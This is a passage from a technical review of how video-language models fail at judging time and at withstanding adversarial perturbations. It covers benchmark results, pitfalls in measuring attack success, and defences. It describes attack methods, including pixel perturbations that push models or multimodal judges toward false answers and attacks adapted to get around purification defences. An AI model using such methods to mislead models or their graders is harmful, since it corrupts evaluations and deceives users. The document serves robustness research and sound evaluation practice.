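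The models did much better on the original videos than on the altered ones. GPT-5.1 was right on 76.7% of the original videos and, based on its overall accuracy of 63.7%, on 50.7% of the altered ones. It got only the original right in 32% of pairs and only the altered video right in 6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 17% and 4%.

Reversed and reordered videos often show less usual events, so this gap fits the idea that models rely on what usually happens. But the mirrored videos must also contribute to GPT-5.1's gap, because the other two tasks have too few half-right pairs to account for all of it. Moving left is no less usual than moving right, so that idea doesn't explain the mirrored videos' part of the gap. Flaws in the altered videos or their answers could also contribute. Du and colleagues had people check every pair, but they don't report a human score to compare with the models'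 scores.

### Speed, duration and force

*TimeBlind* covers a wider range of differences, including whether somebody speeds up or slows down and whether a push is gentle or forceful. Each of its 600 instances has two videos and two questions, such as "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?" Besides pair accuracy, Li and colleagues report a stricter score, which counts an instance as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly for both videos. Guessing would score 6.3%, and people scored 98.2%.

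Given one frame per second, GPT-5 solved 46.3% of instances and Gemini 3 Pro solved 48.2%. GPT-5's score fell to 4.5% when it received a single random frame and to 3.0% when it received all the frames in random order. Solving these instances therefore requires the order of the frames, which GPT-5 can use in some instances but not most.

Du and colleagues later tested two newer models on *TimeBlind* with 32 frames per video. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 27.0%. GPT-5 had scored 48.3% in Li and colleagues' test, also with 32 frames, so the number of frames doesn't explain GPT-5.1's lower score. The two teams used different test software and possibly different reasoning settings, so these scores don't show that OpenAI's models got worse at judging time.

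Scores differ considerably between types of question:

| Model | What happened | How it happened | How events relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 55.4% | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 58.3% | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.5% | 37.3% | 58.3% |

The "How it happened" column covers speed, direction, duration, repetition, force and size of movement. "How events relate" covers causes, overlaps and comparisons, such as whether somebody holds a cup longer than a book. Both columns include duration, but neither isolates it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of force are somewhat subjective, but the high human score suggests that viewers could tell the videos apart.

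The scores are low partly because one frame per second is often too few to measure a duration. An event that lasts 2.5 seconds appears in two or three frames, depending on when sampling starts, and one that lasts 3.5 seconds appears in three or four. If both appear in three, the model can't tell which was longer by counting frames. At five frames per second, the shorter event appears in 12 or 13 frames and the longer one in 17 or 18.

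Denser sampling did help, but only up to a point:

| Frames per second | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 51.0% | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 26.5% |

The improvement at five frames per second suggests that the models had been missing some of the evidence. At ten frames per second, they received about 85 frames for the average 8.5-second video, so the decline can't be due to missing frames. The models apparently made worse use of the frames they received.

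Models also do poorly on direction and speed in TempCompass, an older benchmark of questions about time. In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 16 frames per video. The models scored 92% to 95% on recognising actions and 75% to 84% on the order of events, but only 59% to 67% on speed and 54% to 61% on direction.

### Shapes visible only through motion

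A video can hide a shape in moving noise so that no single frame reveals it. For example, the screen might be filled with random black and white dots that drift upwards inside a cup-shaped area and downwards everywhere else. Viewers see a cup while the clip plays, but it disappears when they pause it, because the dots inside the area look just like the dots outside it.

*Time Blindness* (2025) used similar videos in a benchmark called SpookyBench. People identified about 95% of the videos at 20 frames per second, while four models scored zero. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about models in late 2026.

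Sparse sampling alone would make a model fail on such videos. Suppose the dots move two pixels per frame in a video with 30 frames per second. Qwen3-VL samples a frame every half second by default, so each dot moves 30 pixels between samples. A visual token covers a square 32 pixels wide, so most dots that were in a token's square in one sampled frame have left it by the next sampled frame. To detect the cup, the model would have to match dots across neighbouring squares, and random dots produce many false matches.

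Sparse sampling can't explain the score of zero at 20 frames per second. But naming a hidden object is hard, and a model could detect some of the movement and still score zero. A simpler minimal pair could measure this partial ability. In one video, the dots in the middle would move against the rest, and in the other, all the dots would move together. The question for both would be "Do all the dots move the same way?"

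### A difference that fades inside the model

A model may also encode the order of frames but lose that information before it answers. Shin and colleagues looked for this in the same three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. They used 50 videos from TempCompass with yes/no questions such as "Is the person moving downwards?", where playing the video backwards changes the right answer.

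They ran each video forwards and backwards and compared the model's internal vectors at the last position of the input. The model predicts the start of its answer from this position. With h for the vector and ‖h‖ for its length, the measure at each layer is:

relative difference = ‖h(forwards) − h(backwards)‖ ÷ ‖h(forwards)‖

A result of 0 means the vector is the same for both directions. In all three models, the difference was small in the early layers, rose sharply, peaked in the middle to late layers and declined towards the output. In one example, the middle layers favoured the right answer for the reversed video, but later layers shifted to a wrong one.

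The peak was much smaller when Shin and colleagues showed the models the same videos but asked "Is this video filmed indoors or outdoors?" or "Does a week have seven days?" The models therefore seem to gather information about order mainly when the question requires it.

The researchers tested whether this information affects the answer by adding the difference between the two vectors at the peak to the later layers. Accuracy on TempCompass rose by 2.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.7 for InternVL2.5-8B. Subtracting the difference lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 27.4 points on the order of events and 36.3 points on changes such as an object's colour, but by less than one point on actions and speed, so the difference carries information that the model uses to judge order.

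It is less clear that fading causes many errors. Adding the difference back corrected only a few answers, though this may be a crude way to restore lost information. The reported curve averages all 50 videos, so it doesn't show whether the difference fades more when the model answers wrongly. Some fading may be harmless, because the last layers only have to produce "yes" or "no".

The measure can also fall when no information is lost. If the two vectors differ by 12 at the peak, where the forward vector has a length of 100, and still differ by 12 near the output, where its length is 300, the relative difference drops from 0.12 to 0.04. The drop could still matter, because models usually rescale the vector before they turn it into words, but other information would have outweighed the order without erasing it.

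### Missing movement, lost evidence or habit?

Habit best explains why models still gave the usual order of events after Ahn and colleagues rearranged them. But it can't explain why models confuse left with right, or speeding up with slowing down, when neither is more common. Those errors must come from a failure to perceive the movement or to use what was perceived.

The evidence that models fail to perceive movement is strongest for brief, fast or subtle events. Models did better on *TimeBlind* at five frames per second than at one, and SpookyBench shows that models fail completely to identify shapes from movement alone. For the order of longer events, the video encoder seems less likely to be the problem. Shin and colleagues cite earlier research that found the encoder's output held enough information about time, but the language model failed to use it.

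Results from models that reason before answering also suggest that models leave some evidence unused. On a random 30% of *TimeBlind*, at the same sampling rate, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B solved 36.1% of instances and the standard version solved 25.6%. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. For GPT-5, more reasoning raised the score only from 46.7% to 50.0%.

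Shin and colleagues' findings on fading apply to order and direction but provide little evidence about speed or duration. A video played backwards has the same speed and length as the original, so comparing the two can't show whether a model loses information about speed or duration.

A model can also get the order of events wrong when its expectations outweigh weak evidence from the video, as happens when it misnames an object in an unlikely setting. Suppose it has learned to treat the usual order of two events as 20 times as likely as the reverse, and the video favours the reverse by 5 to 1. The usual order is still favoured by 4 to 1, so the model gives the wrong answer. The same evidence would be enough for a right answer if the two events were unrelated and had no usual order. This would explain how GPT-4o could order four unrelated clips correctly 80% of the time and still fail on nearly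 every rearranged procedure.

A researcher could test this by filming somebody putting a cup and a spoon on a table, then putting on a sock and a shoe, with each pair filmed in both orders. Both orders are normal for the cup and spoon, but putting the shoe on before the sock is unusual. If a model fails only when the shoe goes on first, it is probably relying on the usual order rather than the video. If it also gets the order of the cup and spoon wrong, it has a more general problem with order, and a probe on the visual tokens could show whether the order was lost before the language model received them.

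## How are failures measured, and when can they be reproduced?

Researchers measure failures by comparing a model's answers on altered or constructed videos with its answers on similar videos that should cause no trouble. Without this comparison, ordinary variation in the answers can look like the effect of an attack. To reproduce a failure, someone else has to give the same model the same frames with the same settings. Cutting even one frame from the file can prevent reproduction.

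### Successes that no attack caused

An attack success rate can mislead because some of the model's correct answers on the clean videos may have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right for a total of 55. If a change to the videos only makes the model guess again on those 60, about 11 of the 15 lucky answers become wrong and about 11 of the 45 wrong answers become right. Accuracy stays at 55%, but the attack success rate is 20%, because about 11 of the 55 originally correct answers are now wrong.

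Huang and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. In the earlier example, FMM-Attack had a success rate of 16.33% against LLaVA-NeXT-Video on MSVD-QA, although the model's accuracy rose. Out of every 100 questions, about 8.0 right answers became wrong and 9.4 wrong answers became right. Some or all of the 16.33% may therefore be ordinary changes of answer.

The success rate also depends on how many questions the model answered correctly before the attack. On MSRVTT-QA, FMM-Attack, with full access to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, had a success rate of 28.62%, even though accuracy rose from 29.17% to 29.90%. About 8 right answers per 100 questions became wrong, almost the same as on MSVD-QA. The success rate is much higher than on MSVD-QA because the model started with only 29 right answers per 100 questions, instead of 49.

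Some models change their answers more readily than others. For each target, the table covers six sets of perturbations on MSRVTT-QA, computed with two older methods on the three other models. Accuracy barely fell under any of them, so their success rates roughly indicate how often each target changes its answers anyway.

| Target | Success rate, older methods | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, perturbed by older methods | Success rate, I2V-MLLM |
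|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat | 8% to 10% | 38.9% | 39.2% to 39.7% | 62.4% |
| Chat-UniVi | 13% to 14% | 39.6% | 40.0% to 41.4% | 47.9% |
| Video-LLaMA | 30% to 35% | 31.4% | 30.4% to 32.6% | 79.0% |

A success rate of 30% would be strong evidence of an effect on VideoChat, but could mean nothing on Video-LLaMA. I2V-MLLM's rates are far above these levels, so that attack clearly works. Write a for the share of right answers that change under attack and c for the share that change under a harmless control. If the two kinds of change are independent, the attack's own share is:

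(a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

With c at 32% for Video-LLaMA and 9% for VideoChat, I2V-MLLM's rates drop from 79% to about 69% and from 62% to about 59%.

### Choosing a control

The older attacks in the table are makeshift controls, because they may have caused a few errors themselves. A researcher can do better with controls designed to rule out particular explanations:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
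| The same clean file, asked about again | Random variation in the model and the judge |
| The clean video, re-encoded with the software that saved the altered one | The effect of saving, resizing and compressing |
| The clean video with random noise of equal size | The damage that any noise of that strength would do |
| The clean video with a perturbation computed for a different video | Whether the perturbation has to match the video |

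Random noise can have the same limit, ε, as an attack and still change the video less. Projected gradient descent pushes many colour values all the way to the limit, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε changes each value by only ε/2 on average. A fairer control adds either +ε or −ε to each value at random, or matches the attack's measured average change. It should also alter the same frames and go through the same file format.

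The main comparison in CAVALRY-V includes four earlier attacks but no random noise. The weakest attack, GCMA, lowered the scores of the five open models by only 0.01 or 0.02. If GCMA used the same perturbation budget, ordinary noise damage probably explains little of CAVALRY-V's drops of 0.10 to 0.20 on those models, though a noise control would have tested this directly.

Lucky guesses need a different remedy. The researcher can keep only questions that the model answers correctly in several clean runs. In the earlier example, the probability of guessing correctly three times in a row is 1/64, so only about one of the 60 guessed questions would remain. The success rate without any attack would drop from 20% to about 2%. This works only if the model guesses again in each run. If it always gives the same answer to identical input, the researcher can use slightly different re-encodings of the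 clean video.

### Relative gains and small samples

The 5.9% improvement that Zhang, Hu and colleagues report for CAVALRY-V on GPT-4.1 Mini comes from a drop of 0.18 points compared with 0.17. The scores have only two decimal places, so the true improvement could be anywhere from zero to about 12%, without counting any uncertainty from the sample.

A relative gain can also look large because the earlier attack lowered the score only slightly. The largest gain, 44.4%, is for MiniCPM-o 2.6, where CAVALRY-V lowered the score by 0.13 and the best earlier attack lowered it by 0.09. The overall gain of 22.8% matches the ratio between the summed drops for all seven models, which are 1.13 for CAVALRY-V and 0.92 for the best earlier attacks, or averages of 0.16 and 0.13 per model. Reporting the clean score, the score under each attack and the number of questions would let readers judge whether that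 difference of 0.03 points matters.

A confidence interval shows how much a rate might vary because the researchers happened to test these clips and not others. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, an approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar replaced the main subject in 46 of 128 video pairs (35.9%) at a budget of 1/255. The 95% margin of error is 8.3 points either way, which gives a range of roughly 28% to 44%. To reduce the margin to five points, a study needs about 350 to 400 cases when the rate is between roughly 36% and 50%.

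The interval of 28% to 44% is probably still too narrow, because the pairs share clips and so are not independent. The 128 pairs contain only 152 different clips, rather than 256. If those clips were only as informative as 76 separate pairs, the interval would widen to about 25% to 47%. The researchers also chose the pairs to cover five levels of similarity between the two subjects, so the rate applies to that mix of levels.

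An interval of this kind doesn't cover variation between runs on the same clips. The sampling-rate experiment by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar includes an incidental repeat that shows how large that variation can be. Qwen3-VL receives the same four frames at 0.5 and 1 frame per second, but the researchers computed new perturbations for each rate. Token matching met the strict standard in 74 pairs the first time and 71 the second. With the text-forcing method, the model denied the original subject in 66 pairs the first time and 52 the second, a gap of 11 percentage points. Small numerical differences may have grown over hundreds of updates, or the timestamps in the input may have differed.

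### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

Exact match is the simplest rule and works well for multiple-choice and yes/no questions, but it fails on free text. If the correct answer is "a blue cup", exact match rejects both "a blue mug", which is acceptable, and "a blue cap", which is wrong. Word overlap can't distinguish them either. Each has two words in common with the correct answer, out of four distinct words across the pair, so both score 0.5.

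Word overlap has a further problem in the driving-video study by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, who did not measure how much a model's wording varies without an attack. A simple one-step attack, run for comparison, had "success rates" of 18.1% on Dolphins, 25.2% on Video-LLaVA and 35.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. The rates without any attack could be close to these, though they are no higher unless an attack makes wording more stable.

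An LLM judge can accept "mug" and reject "cap" when the reference answer is "cup", but its errors affect the measured success rate. Suppose an attack makes 10 of 100 right answers wrong, and the judge misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, it will mark 9.5 of the changed answers and 4.5 of the 90 unchanged ones as wrong, so the measured success rate is 14% instead of 10%. If the attack changes 60 answers, the measured rate is 59%. Judge errors therefore matter most for weak attacks and for small differences between attacks.

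Checking the judge requires people to grade a random sample of answers without knowing which came from altered videos. Simple agreement is a poor measure of the result. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

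A judge that accepts every answer gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. Separate counts of the right answers the judge rejected and the wrong answers it accepted are also useful, because the two errors bias a success rate in opposite directions.

The choice of judge also limits comparisons between studies. MMBench-Video normally uses GPT-4-turbo, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o-mini. They used the same judge to grade answers about clean and altered videos, so the drops they measured are meaningful, but their scores may not be comparable with those from other studies that use the benchmark.

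A strict rule that uses several questions, such as the one in the TokRA study, reduces the effect of any single odd answer, but researchers still need a control. If the false subject is closely related to the real one, the model might confirm the false one on the clean video too, so researchers should ask all the questions about the clean video first.

### Judges that look at the picture

Some judges receive a picture or video as well as text, and an attacker can mislead them in the same way as the models they grade. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 750 generated images in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (June 2026). The judges scored how well each image matched the description used to generate it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

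The attack breaks the description into yes/no questions, such as whether an object is present, and alters the pixels to make the judge more likely to answer "yes". It also moves the judge's internal vectors towards those of images that received high scores. With full access to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and pixel changes limited to 8/255, the attack raised the average score by 9 to 14 points under six scoring methods. Random noise changed the averages by at most 0.8 points.

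The same altered images raised the scores given by a larger judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, by 4 to 11 points. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack transferred successfully to GPT-5, but GPT-5's average scores rose by only 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points under three scoring methods. Random noise had raised one of the larger Qwen judge's averages by 0.78 points. The GPT-5 comparison has no noise control, so its results are weak evidence that the attack affected GPT-5.

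Ordinary image damage can also mislead a judge. Blurring the images lowered the scores Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave by up to 12 points, nearly as much as the attack raised them. A researcher who compares a judge's scores for sharp and compressed copies could mistake a change in how the judge scores for a change in the model being tested.

These experiments used images, but the judge in many video studies receives only text. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini compares a model's answer with a reference answer, so altered pixels can't affect it directly. If a judge were given the altered video, the perturbation might lead it to accept the same false account as the model, and the attack's measured success rate would be too low. A judge that needs the video should therefore receive the clean version. Text can also manipulate a judge, according to earlier research that Wang and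 colleagues review, so a person should read the unusual answers.

### Videos kept because they failed once

Researchers who search for adversarial videos often keep the ones that a model gets wrong. Suppose a model always fails on 50 of 1,000 clips and has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 950. In one run, it will fail on about 145 clips. If a researcher keeps only those clips and reports results from the same run, the failure rate is 100%. If the researcher runs the model again on the 145 clips, it will fail on the 50 difficult ones and about 10 of the other 95, a failure rate of about 41%.

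The researcher can fix this by searching for failures in one set of runs and measuring the failure rate in another. Even then, the measured rate applies only to the selected clips. In this example, the failure rate over all 1,000 clips is 14.5%, so the researcher should also report how many clips the search started from.

Trying several settings creates the same bias. If a model has an independent 20% chance of failing under each of five prompts, it has a 67% chance of failing under at least one. A study that reports only the worst result will therefore make failure look more than three times as common as it is under a single prompt. Clips chosen because one model failed on them can also make that model look worse than an equally good model that wasn't used to choose them.

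Selection can also make a result less general without making it false. The TokRA success rates, for example, cover only clips whose main subject Qwen3-VL could name in one word.

A human baseline also needs fresh viewers, because someone who helped choose a clip already knows where to look. The viewers should answer the same question about the same file that the model receives, including any compression, and the report should say whether they could pause and replay it. Even if 20 out of 20 viewers answer correctly, the true error rate among viewers could be as high as about 14%, so the clip may still be difficult for some people.

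Bin Jahlan and colleagues argue that their changes are imperceptible, based on the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. Their full attack averaged 0.82 on one collection and 0.79 on the other. These scores show that the altered frames still resemble the originals, but it would take a test with viewers to show whether people notice the noise and can still tell correctly whether a car stops.

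### Giving the model the same frames

Reproducing a failure starts with the frames. In the TokRA videos, only the ten frames that Qwen3-VL samples from a 150-frame clip at two frames per second carry the perturbation. If these frames are evenly spaced and the sampler rounds to the nearest whole number, their positions are 0, 17, 33, 50, 66, 83, 99, 116, 132 and 149. The table shows what happens if somebody later changes the sampling rate or the length of the file:

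| Change | Frames the model receives | Frames with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Sample at 1 frame per second | 4 | 4 |
| Sample at 4 frames per second | 20 | 2 |
| Cut the first frame of the file | 8 | 1 |

The result in the last row occurs because the sampler rounds its frame count down to an even number. At 29.97 frames per second, 150 frames last just over five seconds, which gives a count slightly above ten, rounded down to ten. With 149 frames, the count is about 9.94, which is rounded down to eight. The eight new positions include only one of the altered frames.

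The attack might fail even at one frame per second, where all four frames carry the perturbation. Qwen3-VL processes frames in pairs, and the attackers optimised frame 0 together with frame 17, but at one frame per second the model pairs frame 0 with frame 50. A report should list the positions of the frames the model received, because the requested rate alone doesn't determine them.

Resolution matters for a similar reason. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar saved their altered images at a size that Qwen3-VL accepts without resizing, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and changes the perturbation. Differences in resolution can also complicate comparisons within a study. In their image experiments, the researchers ran PA-Attack at a higher resolution than their own method, which gave PA-Attack about 2.1 times as many visual tokens. They point out that this should have favoured PA-Attack,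 so it doesn't explain their method's advantage.

Other settings affect how the model turns its input into an answer:

- **Decoding.** Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answer can change from run to run.
- **Prompt.** They optimised the text-forcing attack for "What is the main object or activity in this video?" but tested it with an added instruction to give only the name. The extra sentence may account for part of the attack's poor results.
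- **Numerical precision.** Bin Jahlan and colleagues ran their models in two different 16-bit number formats. The formats round numbers differently, which can tip the answer when two words are almost equally probable.

Researchers can save an open model's weights and run them again years later. With a commercial model, they depend on the provider, which may update the model, change how it samples frames or withdraw the version they tested. They should record the exact version name, the date and the reasoning setting, and save every answer. They can also ask a fixed set of questions about ordinary videos before and after the main test. If accuracy on these questions changes by more than its usual variation, the service has probably changed.

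Suppose a commercial model fails on 30 of 50 constructed videos in March and on 12 of them in October. The newer version may be better at the skill being tested, or the provider may have raised the sampling rate so that more frames show the event. Testing the October version at the old rate would help distinguish these explanations, if the service allows it.

### Compression, uploads and filming a screen

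Compressing a video can erase a perturbation of one step out of 255. A codec, the software that compresses video, predicts each block of pixels from nearby blocks or other frames. It then converts the prediction error into coefficients and rounds each one. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 10, a coefficient of 43 becomes 40. A perturbation that raises the coefficient to 44 is lost, because 44 also rounds to 40. If the perturbation raises it to 46, the result is 50, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 10. Because rounding removes some changes and enlarges others, compression alters the pattern of a perturbation as well as its strength.

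Most online video also stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, both horizontally and vertically. An attack that changes each pixel's red, green and blue values independently therefore loses some of its colour pattern, while its changes to brightness survive better.

To measure how much of an attack's effect survives compression, a researcher needs the clean video, the altered video and a re-encoded copy of each. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly on the clean video. It gets 60 of them wrong on the altered video, 25 on its re-encoded copy and 10 on the re-encoded clean video. Compression alone leaves 90 answers correct, so the error rate attributable to the perturbation after compression is (25 − 10) ÷ 90, or 17%. Without the re-encoded clean copy, the researcher would have attributed the full 25% to the perturbation.

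Platforms usually convert an uploaded video into several versions at different resolutions, and any of them may have a different frame rate from the original. A researcher testing an upload should therefore download the version that the model would receive and record its size, codec and date. Compressing the video locally is a useful first test, but the settings may differ from the platform's.

Filming a screen alters the video even more. The camera resizes the picture, changes its colours and may blend two neighbouring frames. The recording also starts at an unpredictable moment, so the model may sample frames next to the altered ones. If an attacker altered 10 of 150 frames and the model sampled ten at random, an average of only 0.7 of the sampled frames would be altered, so an attack meant to survive filming would have to alter every frame.

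In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarially perturbed pictures, photographed them with a phone and found that an image classifier still misread many of them. Perturbations computed in one step survived printing and photographing better than those refined over many steps, which suggests that more finely tuned patterns are more fragile. Because they tested an image classifier on printed still pictures, their results don't provide a success rate for a video-language model that reads a filmed screen.

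Constructed test videos usually still work after re-encoding because people can see the evidence in them, and compression is designed to preserve what people see. Shapes made of moving dots are an exception, because random dots are hard to compress and the codec may blur them until neither people nor models can see the shape. Filming a test video can also hide a small object or a brief movement. Viewers should therefore check that the evidence is still visible in the re-encoded or filmed copy before an error is attributed to the model.

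### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column of this checklist describes an invented test of whether a model can follow a ball hidden under one of two cups:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording and right answers | "Is the ball under the left cup at the end?" Yes for one video in each pair, no for the other |
| Videos | How they were made and what differs within a pair | 40 filmed pairs; the ball goes under the left or right cup, then a hand swaps the cups once |
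| Selection | Number of videos tried and reasons for dropping any | 10 pilot pairs discarded; all 40 test pairs filmed afterwards and kept |
| File | Length, frame rate, resolution, codec | 10 seconds, 30 frames per second, 1280 × 720, H.264 |
| Input | Number and positions of sampled frames | 40 evenly spaced frames from first to last; list saved with the results |
| Model | Version, numerical precision, date | Open model with 8 billion parameters, saved weights, bfloat16, 7 October 2026 |
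| Prompt and decoding | Full prompt, token limit, randomness | The question plus "Answer yes or no"; greedy decoding, at most 10 tokens |
| People | Number of viewers, viewing conditions, score | 12 new viewers, one video from each pair, replay allowed; 472 of 480 answers right |
| Control | The same test without the suspected difficulty | 40 matching pairs with no swap; both answers right in 37 |
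| Grading | Rule, and treatment of invalid answers | Exact match; anything except "yes" or "no" counts as wrong; no invalid answers |
| Repeats | Fresh runs and re-encoded copies | Both answers right in 6 pairs at first, 6 in a second run and 7 after re-encoding |
| Result | Counts, rate and interval | 6 of 40 pairs, or 15%; interval 7% to 29% |

The interval comes from Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the simpler formula for small samples and low rates. The second run uses the same videos, so it doesn't double the sample to 80 pairs.

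For a perturbed video, the report should also include the budget, the attacker's access to the model, any surrogate model, which frames the attacker altered, and the results with random noise and after re-encoding.

The interval in the cup example includes 25%, the pair accuracy expected from guessing, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or made a consistent mistake. The saved answers can help distinguish the two. If, in 31 of the 40 pairs, the model's answers to both videos match where the ball went in, the model probably ignored the swap, because guessing would produce this pattern in only about 10 pairs.

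## Which defences help, and against which kind of video?

A defence helps only if it acts at the stage where the error arises. Cleaning a frame's pixels can weaken an adversarial perturbation, but it can't recover an event in frames that the sampler skipped. Training a model to use the order of events doesn't stop adversarial perturbations from distorting its image encoder's output.

| Cause of the error | Defences that address it | Main limit |
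|---|---|---|
| Calculated pixel changes | Adversarial training, purification | Attackers can adapt to the defence |
| Event missing from the sampled frames | Denser, randomised or repeated sampling | More frames or more runs cost more |
| Detail lost in token compression | Less compression | More visual tokens |
| Order or direction that the model ignores | Training on altered videos, corrections inside the model | Modest and uneven gains |

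### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbed pictures by including them in its training. For each training picture, the developer computes a perturbation that misleads the current version of the model, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. With θ for the model's weights, x for a picture and L for the loss on the correct answer, the aim is:

choose θ to make the average of [the largest L(θ, x + δ) that any δ within the budget can cause] as small as possible.

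The developer has to recompute the perturbations as the model changes. With three steps of projected gradient descent per picture, training takes roughly four times the usual computation.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) measured how much this helps, but only on still images. They fitted LLaVA-1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with several image encoders and attacked each version with full access to its weights. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures, with 500 pictures from each set. The stronger attack tried several reference answers and attacked the most resistant pictures again at higher numerical precision.

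| Image encoder | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Stronger attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE: CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L: adversarial training from the start | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

At 4/255, the simpler attack left accuracy on the OK-VQA set at 11.7% with ordinary CLIP, 30.4% with FARE and 47.9% with AdvXLCLIP-L.

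FARE keeps its vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so a developer can swap it into an existing model without retraining the language model. Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits how robust FARE can become. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on a web-scale set of perturbed pictures and their captions, and the language model has to be trained to work with it. An encoder trained only to classify perturbed pictures did worse than FARE, so captions seem to matter as well as perturbations.

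Adversarial training also failed when it started from ordinary CLIP. Average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 54.6% to 36.5%, and the stronger attack still reduced accuracy to zero. The best results came from keeping a robust encoder fixed while training the rest of the model on perturbed pictures.

Making CLIP more robust also makes LLaVA perform worse on ordinary pictures. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, LLaVA's F1 score (which penalises both missed and invented objects) was 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 84.8 with the most robust version. The stronger attack still removed about 40% of that last version's accuracy on the four question sets.

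It is uncertain how well these results carry over to video. A robust encoder should help, but a video gives the attacker many more colour values to change. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar needed changes of only 1/255 or 2/255 in these values to replace the main subject in many of Qwen3-VL's answers. Repeating their attack on a video-language model with a robust encoder would test this directly.

### Purification, and attackers who know about it

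Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the model receives the frames, so it doesn't require retraining. There are three common approaches:

- Compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation.
- Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike. Total variation minimisation, for example, looks for a picture that stays close to the original but has smaller differences between neighbours.
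- Diffusion adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a model trained to remove noise to reconstruct a clean picture.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a plain wall have red values of 120, 121, 119 and 120 because an attacker changed the middle two by one. Smoothing can return all four to 120 while leaving the sharp edge of a ball intact. But if the middle values were 123 and 124 because they showed a faint, distant ball, the same smoothing might remove it. Diffusion has a similar weakness, since the reconstructed image may contain what usually appears in such a scene instead of what was there.

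A defence can look strong only because the attacker ignored it. Compression rounds values, so a very small change usually leaves the result the same. The gradient is then zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if it weren't there, then choose changes large enough to survive it. The attacker optimises L(D(V + δ)) instead of L(V + δ), where D is the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the loss over many random versions of it.

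In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on gradients that ordinary attacks couldn't use. The three researchers adapted their attacks to those seven defences, and defeated six completely and one partly.

Malik and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to a picture before LLaVA receives it. The noise raised accuracy on attacked pictures from near zero to about the level of robust models, while only slightly reducing accuracy on clean ones. It did so even though the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over several noisy copies. It also brought the encoder's vectors for attacked pictures closer to those for the clean originals, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. But the noise did not protect against an attacker who had full access and adapted completely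 to the defence, so a deployer shouldn't rely on it if the attacker can study the whole system.

Warning the model in the prompt that a picture might be perturbed helped even less. Under the stronger attack, it only slightly improved the performance of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

### Why cleaned frames don't restore lost evidence

Purification acts on frames that the sampler has already chosen. In the earlier notation, with φ for frame sampling, D for purification and M for the model, the answer becomes M(D(φ(V)), Q). Suppose two videos differ only between the sampled frames, so that a ball falls in one and stays on the table in the other. Then φ(V) is identical for both, and so is D(φ(V)), so purification can't help the model tell them apart.

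In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested eleven such defences on five open video-language models. Each test video showed something that the undefended model had failed to report. The evidence appeared in few or none of the 32 sampled frames in some videos, and in every frame in others. The researchers measured how often the model reported the content after a defence had cleaned the frames. They tested 825 combinations of model, defence, type of video and type of content, with 100 videos for each.

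Most of the 825 detection rates were zero or in single digits. The average was 4.9% for videos whose evidence was mostly missing from the sampled frames and 3.0% for videos with evidence in every frame. The defence may not have repaired anything in some of these detections, since any change to the pixels can change an answer that was close to the decision boundary. All the test videos contained the content, so the test doesn't measure how often a defence caused false alarms.

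The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence:

| Factor | Share of the variation in detection rates |
|---|---|
| Model | 25.4% |
| Type of content | 9.4% |
| Type of video | 7.9% |
| Defence | 3.1% |
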